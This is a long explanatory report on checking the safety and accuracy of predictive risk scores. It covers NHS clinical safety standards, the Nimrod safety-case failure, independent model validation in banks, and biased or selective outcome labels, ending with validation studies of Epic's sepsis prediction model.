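In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients who already have sepsis. They defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and retrained the system with a penalty for each one. Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous choices in 984,269 past treatment decisions. The original system would have recommended 20,079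 and the retrained system 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors made.

These counts come from the training data, and the penalty targeted the same four decisions that the researchers then counted, so some improvement was almost certain. The results are more informative about the requirements. When blood pressure was very low, doctors made the supposedly hazardous choice 54% of the time, and more often when the patient was less ill. Either intensive care doctors make this mistake constantly or the definition also includes many sensible decisions. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that medicine has no clear cut-off for low blood pressure. Developers can use AMLAS to show that a model meets its requirements, but clinicians still have to decide whether the requirements are right.

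### The NHS clinical safety standards

The National Health Service in England includes safety cases in its rules for software. Standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Under both, a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees a hazard log and a safety case report. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, explain that one manufacturer's report can serve every customer, but each customer must assess its own deployment. For the sepsis alert, the vendor would cover the calculation and the message, while the hospital would cover the threshold, who carries the phone at night and what staff do when the system is down. Under NHS guidance, a manufacturer that has followed ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for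 medical devices, must still meet DCB0129.

DCB0160 puts a duty on the deploying organisation before use, which is close to what the American hospital survey found missing. Few organisations seem to carry it out. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of the digital tools they received safety data for, 17.3% had both reports and 70.1% had neither. The median organisation had both reports for about a quarter of its tools, and only 13 of the 204 organisations that replied had both for every tool they used. The figures cover digital tools of all kinds, so the rate for risk scores could be higher or lower.

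Lack of staff explains part of this. In a follow-up study from August 2026, described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time safety officers. The average trust reported 107 tools, so each full-time officer would cover about 80. This understates the workload, because many officers do the work on top of another job. Other causes included poor understanding of the standards and weak oversight, and nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance.

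NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. This is weaker than a duty to comply, though Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements. Parliament has since strengthened the duty to "must comply" and extended it to IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use those powers for future versions. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

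NHS England also accepts that the current standards do not deal adequately with AI. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025), an opinion piece, attributes this to the standards having been developed when software was predictable and had fixed logic. That criticism fits a chatbot better than a typical risk score, since most sepsis models give the same score for the same inputs between updates. But the patients and the data change, and a hazard log that nobody reopens after launch will not reflect those changes.

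### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from the official review of a military accident. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that those who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a box-ticking exercise. The manufacturer left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser approved the work without examining it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the design flaws behind the fire.

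Leveson's more general objection is that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to find it. A hospital that has already paid for its sepsis alert and announced a launch date is in this position.

Haddon-Cave's review proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system. Safety researchers including Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want whoever writes a safety case to set out the strongest reasons to doubt each claim and then answer them. Both proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence that either prevents accidents. In the NHS study, Oskrochi and colleagues counted documents, so some of the 17.3% may be Nimrod-style paperwork. A team without a report may also have thought hard about the hazards, but other people need a report before they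 can challenge the team's reasoning or expose its flaws.

### Independent validation in banks

Banks have long had a formal role for people who challenge models. In 2011 American regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that told banks to have models validated by people who had not built them and had no stake in the result. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the central idea of "effective challenge". Challengers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the organisation to get them fixed. The Nimrod's independent adviser was a challenger in name but did not do the work.

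Validators examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep checking after launch. They normally finish the first validation before the bank uses the model. If an urgent business need forces earlier use, the bank should tell those affected about the model's limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Vendor models need validation too, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. At the invented hospital, a statistician from outside the sepsis team could do this job, provided the chief executive will delay the launch if the statistician advises it. A small hospital could share a statistician with neighbouring hospitals.

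Under the new guidance, supervisors will not criticise a bank for non-compliance alone, although they can still act on unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the regulators partly wanted "to reduce unnecessary burden", and KPMG (2026) reports that they plan to ask for information on AI models separately.

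Different incentives also limit how far the banks' practice transfers to public agencies. The guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences. A bank with a bad credit model loses its own money, but when a welfare office wrongly flags a claimant, the harm falls on the claimant. An agency that copied the banks' rules would need to rank its models by the harm they could do to the people they score. Otherwise, a cheap model that delays thousands of payments would count as immaterial.

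### How many clean cases are enough

A challenger will soon want to know how much testing supports a claim such as "this failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases". Suppose the true failure rate is p and the hospital tests n independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

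The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean cases, and more if any of them fails.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 47,000 |
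| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 63,000 |

The cases that count depend on the failure being tested. If the concern is that an alert fires but reaches nobody, only fired alerts count. The hospital flags about 140 patients a month, so at one alert each, it could show a failure rate below 1% in just over two months. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take nearly 18 years.

The hospital could instead send 30,000 automatic test messages in one night. These would be nowhere near 30,000 independent cases, because they would all pass through the same server on the same evening, with the same staff rota loaded. They also would not test what happens when the rota changes. Similarly, a hundred patients produce 9,600 scores in a day, but one faulty lab feed could spoil them all. A major software update weakens the evidence further, since the clean cases came from the old version.

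In 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how severe these limits become. Regulators of passenger aircraft wanted critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or over 300,000 years for a single system. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that, for someone who starts with no other information, a period without a failure gives only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. A hospital with 30,000 clean cases would therefore have roughly a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 30,000. Other evidence, such as a careful design process, can raise confidence, but they doubted that it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

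Risk scores rarely need to be as reliable as aircraft controls. The 3/n rule also does not apply to the model's ordinary misses, because the hospital knows there will be some and aims to estimate their rate. If the true sensitivity is 80%, about 250 patients with sepsis are enough to measure it to within five percentage points. The hospital sees that many in under eight months, and past records can supply them sooner. Testing can therefore measure how often the common errors occur. For rare breakdowns, the hospital has to rely more on hazard analysis and on backups, such as a second clinician who gets unanswered messages.

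### Whether the methods fit risk scores

Most studies of these methods in machine learning show that people can apply them but don't show that they reduce harm. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six technology companies, who liked the structure of FMEA and STPA after a five-minute introduction to each. None was an expert in safety engineering. Several doubted that their employers would make time for either method, because companies reward product teams for launching products. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both methods to the development of text-to-image software in a case study. Neither this study nor the Dutch sepsis analysis compared harm with and without the method.

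However, these methods seem to be an imperfect fit for AI risk scores. Unlike a failed brake, a sepsis alert that misses 12 patients a month may be working exactly as its developers expected. FMEA gives such a miss the top score for occurrence every time, and no affordable redesign will bring that score down to 1. STPA works better because it defines the hazard as an untreated patient rather than a missing alert. A miss matters most if nurses have stopped looking for sepsis themselves. The requirement to continue routine checks addresses this directly, and the hospital can test whether staff follow it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that, for AI in general, fixing hazards component by component may not reduce the harm people suffer.

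Harm from scores is also often small for each person and spread over many. On an FMEA form, a one-day delay to a benefit payment might get a severity of 2, whether it affects ten honest claimants or 10,000. The example scale in the NHS standards rates harm to several patients above the same harm to one, but it doesn't distinguish several patients from several thousand. The form also wouldn't show whether the delays fall mostly on one group. DWP's flags, for example, fell more heavily on claimants aged 55 to 65. A deploying organisation can add this information by estimating how many people each failure would affect, in total and in each group.

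The hardest problem is that a score often has no specification to test against. Nobody can write down everything a sepsis model should do for every patient, the way engineers can state how quickly a brake must stop a train, and some of the relevant information is never entered into the computer. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis*, a review, gives the example of fluid that patients lose through their skin and breath. Hospitals can't record this loss electronically, so software may recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see is already swollen with it. The deploying organisation can still set testable requirements for the system around the model: a lowest acceptable sensitivity, a maximum number of alerts per nurse, a time limit for a response, and the right of doctors to overrule the software at the bedside.

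## Why recorded outcomes can be a false ground truth

A hospital that sets a minimum sensitivity for its sepsis alert has to know which patients had sepsis. The records it checks can be wrong about this even when they contain no typing errors. Staff may never have investigated a case, or they may have recorded something close to the outcome instead of the outcome itself. They may also have prevented the outcome by acting on a high score, or written down an opinion that later readers take for a fact.

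### Outcomes that nobody looked for

A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, gave this problem its name and used bail as their example. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses it in a short formula. Y* is the true outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not), Z is 1 if anyone was able to observe it and 0 if not, and Y is what the record shows:

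Y = Z × Y*

When nobody investigates a case (Z = 0), the data record no problem (Y = 0), whether or not there was one. In a benefits database, a fraud that nobody investigated therefore looks the same as an honest claim.

Decision-makers also know things that aren't in the record. Of two defendants with identical files, a judge may detain the one who made threats in the courtroom. The defendants who are released are then less risky than detained defendants with the same files, so a model trained on the released group will underestimate the risk of those who stayed in jail.

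*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, policing, credit and financial audits. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the disease takes an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much as an electrocardiogram, so developers can test the software only on patients whose doctors ordered a scan. The disease is probably more common among these patients than among everyone who has an electrocardiogram. The positive predictive value measured in testing would then be too high for patients whose doctors suspected nothing, who are the people the software could help most.

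D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether the software or the loan officers were right when officers made a loan the software would have refused, but there was no record when officers refused a loan the software would have approved. Suppose the software would approve 600 applicants, and officers had approved 500 of them, of whom 50 defaulted. The default rate among all 600 could be anywhere from 8%, if the other 100 would all have repaid, to 25%, if none would have. Ten times as many records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

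Researchers have tried to narrow such ranges without collecting new outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues compare the software with the most lenient decision-makers, who leave the fewest outcomes unknown. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the differences between decision-makers, but calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer "overly strong". The standard correction for an unrepresentative sample is to give extra weight to under-represented kinds of case. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), this often fails even if the record holds everything the decision-makers knew, because staff may never investigate certain kinds of case, which leaves no recorded outcomes to weight.

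The records also can't show how much fraud investigators miss. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) models the chance that a case has a fraud label as (1 − η) × the true chance of fraud, where η is the share of frauds that go undetected. If 16% of one type of claim have a fraud label, the true rate could be 16% with none missed or 20% with a fifth missed, and the labels fit both equally well. The method can determine η exactly only if fraud is practically certain in some type of case.

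### A random audit of unflagged cases

The most direct remedy is to investigate some of the cases that were not flagged. Suppose an agency scores 10,000 cases, flags 1,000 and confirms 300 of them. It then investigates a random sample of 450 of the 9,000 unflagged cases and finds 9 true cases.

| | Cases | Investigated | True cases found | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
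| Unflagged | 9,000 | 450 | 9 | 180 |

Each audited case stands for 20 unflagged ones, so the 9 misses imply about 180. The formula is:

sensitivity = confirmed flags ÷ (confirmed flags + misses found × unflagged cases ÷ audited cases)

This gives an estimated sensitivity of 300 ÷ 480, or about 62%. Before the audit, every known true case had been flagged, so a naive analyst would have reported a sensitivity of 100%. The estimated base rate also rises from 3% to 4.8%.

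Nine misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1.1% to 3.8%, which puts sensitivity between roughly 47% and 76%. This rules out a sensitivity of 90%, but an agency that requires 70% would still not know whether the score passes. Auditing 1,800 cases with the same miss rate would narrow the sensitivity range to about 55% to 70%.

The audit works only if the agency picks unflagged cases at random and reviewers examine them as thoroughly as flagged ones. If reviewers overlook a fifth of the true cases in both the flagged and unflagged groups, the sensitivity estimate of 62% is still correct, but the true base rate is 6% rather than the estimated 4.8%. If they overlook a fifth only among the unflagged cases, because they expect to find nothing there, true sensitivity is 57%. The agency can prevent this by mixing the two groups in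 one queue and hiding which cases were flagged.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the US tax agency, the IRS, randomly selects about 15,000 tax returns a year for a close to line-by-line examination. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a score that helps select returns for ordinary audits. The IRS leaves the results of ordinary audits out of the training data, which keeps the score from merely reflecting where auditors have looked before. Even the random examinations miss some unreported income, so the agency adjusts its estimates to allow for it.

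### Cost in place of illness

A complete record can still measure the wrong thing. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is easier to obtain. In the best-known case, American health systems used a commercial score to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the developer had trained the score to predict medical costs.

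Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined the score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers tested whether the same score meant the same thing for both groups:

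average outcome of Black patients with score R = average outcome of White patients with score R

Black and White patients with high risk scores had similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. In the top 5% of scores, care cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs each year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons given in the paper include obstacles such as transport, and differences in trust and in how doctors treat patients. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

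The researchers then trained three new models on the same data with different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
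| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A buyer who looked only at the cost column would have picked the first model. It leads that column by only a few percentage points, while the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Changing the label to a mixture of health and cost, while keeping the input data and training method the same, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. A deploying organisation can't usually retrain a vendor's model, but it can ask the vendor what the label was and compare groups at equal scores on a measure closer to its purpose.

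The study changed the advice that developers receive more than it changed routine testing. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the case as its example of label bias and asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, researchers still have no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use produce biased results. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* questions the common advice to give a model all the data available. If the label is arrests, for example, adding a person's neighbourhood may make the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime, partly because police patrol some streets more than others.

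Proxy and selective labels often occur together. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that pre-trial risk scores use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, and that courts observe re-arrest only for defendants on bail. A random audit could fill in the missing outcomes, but it would still record re-arrests, so the score would also need a better proxy.

### When staff prevent the predicted outcome

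Once staff act on a score, they change the outcomes that the organisation later uses to judge it. Suppose a hospital flags 1,000 patients whose true risk of a complication is 40%. Staff treat 900 of them, and treatment halves the risk. The complication then occurs in 180 of the treated patients and 40 of the others, which is 22% of the total. In general:

observed risk = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × reduction from treatment)

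Here that is 40% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 22%. The score was correct and staff used it well, but it now appears to overstate the risk by a factor of almost two.

Retraining the model on the new records would make things worse. The model would estimate these patients' risk at 22%, below the treatment threshold of 30%, so it would no longer flag them. If staff then stopped treating them, 400 would have the complication instead of 220. The next retraining would raise the score back to 40%, and the cycle would start again.

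The hospital could divide the observed 22% by 0.55 to recover the original 40%, but it would need to know from elsewhere how well the treatment works. The calculation also assumes that staff chose whom to treat without regard to risk, when in practice they tend to treat the sickest first. A sounder approach is to record who received treatment and build the model to predict what would happen without it. Another is to compare patients whose clinicians see the score with those whose clinicians don't.

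### Predictions that make themselves come true

A harmful score can look accurate for the same reason. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all patients near the end of life. To spare some of them the side effects, the centre decides to treat only those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner without it, as the model predicted.

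Some invented numbers show the effect, with equal numbers of patients in each group.

| | Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (all treated) | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| After (only slow-growing treated) | 60% | 25% | 0.68 |

Withholding treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours causes 15 more of every 100 to die within six months, but it also raises the model's AUC. The difference in survival between these patients and the others grows, so the model separates those who die from those who survive more clearly. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

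So a change in AUC has no fixed meaning. The paper works out what it indicates in a simple setting, where the hospital treated everyone or no one before adopting the model, and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature.

| Who gets treatment under the score | Earlier practice | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
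| Patients with the best outlook | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best outlook | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Real hospitals rarely fit any row exactly, because doctors were already treating some patients and not others. The table is more useful as a warning against withdrawing a score because its AUC fell, or keeping one because its AUC held up.

Calibration gives a better signal, but a limited one. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but the hospital would see 25%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can stay well calibrated after launch only if it changes no treatment decisions, or if the decisions it changes make no difference to outcomes. Perfect calibration before and after launch therefore means the score was useless for deciding on treatment. A gap alone does not prove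 harm, because a new drug or a different mix of patients can also cause one. If the hospital retrains the model, the new version will predict 25% and the gap will close, but the patients will still go without radiotherapy.

### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues put both kinds of feedback into one mathematical framework, which they called performative prediction. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued much earlier that a published economic forecast alters the activity it describes and so invalidates itself, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. Later scholars answered that a forecast can, in principle, equal the outcome it causes if outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps.

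Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed set of data. In Perdomo's framework the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model, D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that arise once people use it, and loss for the size of its error on one case z, the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z, θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

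A test on past records uses data from before the model existed, so it doesn't measure how accurate the model is once in use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a repeated cycle in which developers fit a model and its use then shifts the data. Perdomo and colleagues found that repeated retraining settles down if small changes to the model cause small enough changes in the data. A hard treatment threshold can easily violate this condition, as in the score that swung between 40% and 22%.

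A model's predictions can stabilise without leading to good results. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that developers can always find calibrated predictions, even when the predictions influence events, but that these predictions are not always desirable. The retrained radiotherapy model would be an example of a stable, well-calibrated model with undesirable results. A hospital can use the framework to check whether its predictions match the outcomes they help produce, but it also has to count how many patients survive.

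### Labels that record a colleague's judgement

Some labels record what an employee decided, like the declined requests that DWP counts as correct flags. Amsterdam's welfare office trained a model on similarly subjective labels. Suppose 300 of 1,000 flagged claims are fraudulent, and reviewers decline 90% of the fraudulent claims and 20% of the honest ones. They decline 270 + 140 = 410 claims, so the positive predictive value appears to be 41% when it is really 30%. The 140 honest claimants who were declined count as correct flags. If the agency trains its next model on these decisions, that model will learn to flag people like them.

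An agency can correct the figure if it knows how often reviewers make each mistake:

true share = (share declined − share of honest claims declined) ÷ (share of fraudulent claims declined − share of honest claims declined)

This gives (0.41 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30. To estimate the two error rates, the agency can have people who don't know the first decision investigate a random sample of approved and declined claims more thoroughly. Successful appeals help too, but many people with a good case never appeal.

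Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found in simulations that a related method beat the alternatives except when the experts shared a bias. Reviewers with the same training and targets could well share a bias.

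The wording of the question also matters. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes labels that record a fact, such as whether an object appears in a picture, from labels that record whether someone broke a rule. The choice between them changes a trained model's judgements. An agency that needs both can store them in separate fields, such as "payslip contradicts stated income" and "request declined".

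### The objection from cost and ethics

Random audits take staff away from cases that are more likely to be fraudulent, and most of the people audited have done nothing wrong (441 of 450 in the worked example). Henderson and colleagues note that critics have attacked the IRS's random audits on these grounds, and that the agency has been doing fewer of them.

The researchers propose combining the two purposes. Every return has some chance of selection, and riskier returns have a higher one. Each result is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a return with a one in 50 chance counts as 50 returns. The researchers tested this by simulating 600 audits a year on random-audit records up to 2014.

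| How the simulation chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Mixed | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

The mixed method gave up about 5% of the revenue and removed nearly all the systematic error. But its estimates varied about twice as much from run to run as those from a random sample, so an agency that needs a precise figure would have to do more audits or accept less revenue. *Hidden Tails* (2026) offers a related way to economise by collecting missing outcomes where each one removes the most uncertainty for its cost.

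An audit's size depends mainly on how many misses it needs to find, and much less on how many cases the agency handles. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024 to 2025, so an audit of 450 would cover about one in 3,100. A small office would have to audit a large share of its cases to learn as much, so it may do better to pool results with other offices. Agencies of any size can reduce the burden on honest people by first checking records they already hold and by continuing payments during the review.

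The ethical objection is stronger where the missing outcome is dangerous. A court can't release defendants at random to complete its data, and a hospital can't withhold a treatment it knows works. But testing a score does not require an untreated group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the score to a randomly chosen group of clinicians. Those without it still treat patients as they see fit, so the trial withholds only a prediction whose benefit nobody has yet shown. Such trials are expensive, and Joshi and colleagues suggest preparing for them with silent trials and statistical simulations of the score's effect. The simulations rest on assumptions that may not hold. If an organisation can afford neither an audit nor a trial, it can still report a range, such as the 8% to 25% in the loan example, and refuse to use the score if the worse end of that range would be unacceptable.

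## Checking a score against past local records

Before a purchased score affects anyone, an organisation can run it on its own past cases and compare the flags with what happened to those people. Statisticians call this local retrospective validation. It is the cheapest test that uses real cases, and it can expose a bad score even when the records are imperfect. The best-documented example is Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted by the time a large independent test appeared in 2021.

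### Setting up the test

The analyst first needs a score for every past case. If the software has already been storing scores, the analyst mostly has to extract them, as in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Otherwise the hospital or the vendor has to replay old records through the model, giving it only the information that was in the system at each moment. If a nurse took blood at 9:00 and the laboratory filed the result at 11:00, the model must not receive the result until 11:00, because it would not have it any earlier on the ward.

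The test should include every case the tool would have scored over some period, and none that the developers used to train it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They trained it on local patients from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 hospital visits from March to August 2024. In about 68% of those visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Such patients rarely have sepsis and are fairly easy to tell apart from those who do. The AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, so a hospital that wants alerts for admitted patients should base its plans on the lower figure.

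Next comes the definition of the outcome. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Even small variations within one definition can change a model's measured performance. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* used intensive care records to compare three interpretations of when sepsis begins under Sepsis-3. The number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the interpretation. The choice of interpretation changed the AUC by up to 6%, while the best model beat the others by 1% to 5%.

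A hospital should therefore pick the definition closest to the decision it wants to improve, and have clinicians read a sample of records to check that the computer applied it correctly. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 records, which is enough to catch a gross programming error, but finding no errors in 35 records would still be compatible with an error rate of about 8%.

The analyst must also decide which scores to count. A score that rises after the doctor has ordered antibiotics cannot speed up the order, so the fairest test uses only scores recorded before the first sign that staff suspected the illness.

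If the score is already in use, its alerts may have changed how patients were treated and what was recorded. The simplest remedy is to test the score on cases from before its launch. Another is to exclude every stay in which staff could have seen an alert, as the 2021 researchers did at the University of Michigan's hospital. A later study at the same hospital included those stays and found almost the same AUC (0.62, compared with 0.63), so the alerts probably had little effect on the result there.

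Finally, the analyst should report results for each group of people as well as the total. Among the patients studied by Tuttle and colleagues, the second version of the model had an AUC of 0.86 overall but 0.75 for those over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. For patients under 34 the AUC was 0.87, yet at the chosen threshold the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases, compared with 62% overall. With 54 cases in the youngest group, the true figure could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%, which is poor even at the upper end.

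With so many choices, someone who wants a score to pass can usually find a version of the test it passes. The organisation can guard against this by writing down the cases, the definition, the time window and the lowest acceptable results before it sees any results.

### The Michigan test

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's hospital had a licence for it. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee overseeing machine learning there, and colleagues checked the model against 38,455 stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They used the hospital's alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested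 range.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The AUC was 0.63. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and about one alert in eight was correct. If staff had reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

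The researchers also found that 660 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged received antibiotics on time anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, or one patient for every 38 stays with an alert. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the researchers as writing that the tool identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. That percentage is too low, because it divides the 183 by all patients with sepsis. About 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed also received antibiotics on time, so clinicians were late for roughly 870 patients. The model flagged about 21% of those.

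In a statement printed in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic said that its model would probably have identified the same 183 patients when others might have missed them. It also objected that Michigan had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net" and had skipped the tuning that should come before live use.

The objection about the threshold partly applies to the false alerts. A higher threshold would have produced fewer of them, though it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The objection does not apply to the AUC, which does not depend on any threshold. Tuning could not have raised the AUC much either, because the first version gave fixed weights to its inputs. Customers could change the threshold and how staff responded to alerts, but not the order in which the model ranked patients.

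### Why the vendor's figure was higher

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that his evaluation and Epic's had measured different things. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing habits vary between departments and hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

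*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) had given an early sign of the timing problem. In its local check of 8,206 stays at UCHealth, the score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first tested the patient's lactate, a blood measurement that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.73, and 44% of its flags were correct, compared with 12% at Michigan. The difference was partly because sepsis was more common at UCHealth, where it occurred in 18% of stays, compared with 7% at Michigan. At Michigan's rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 20% of flags correct.

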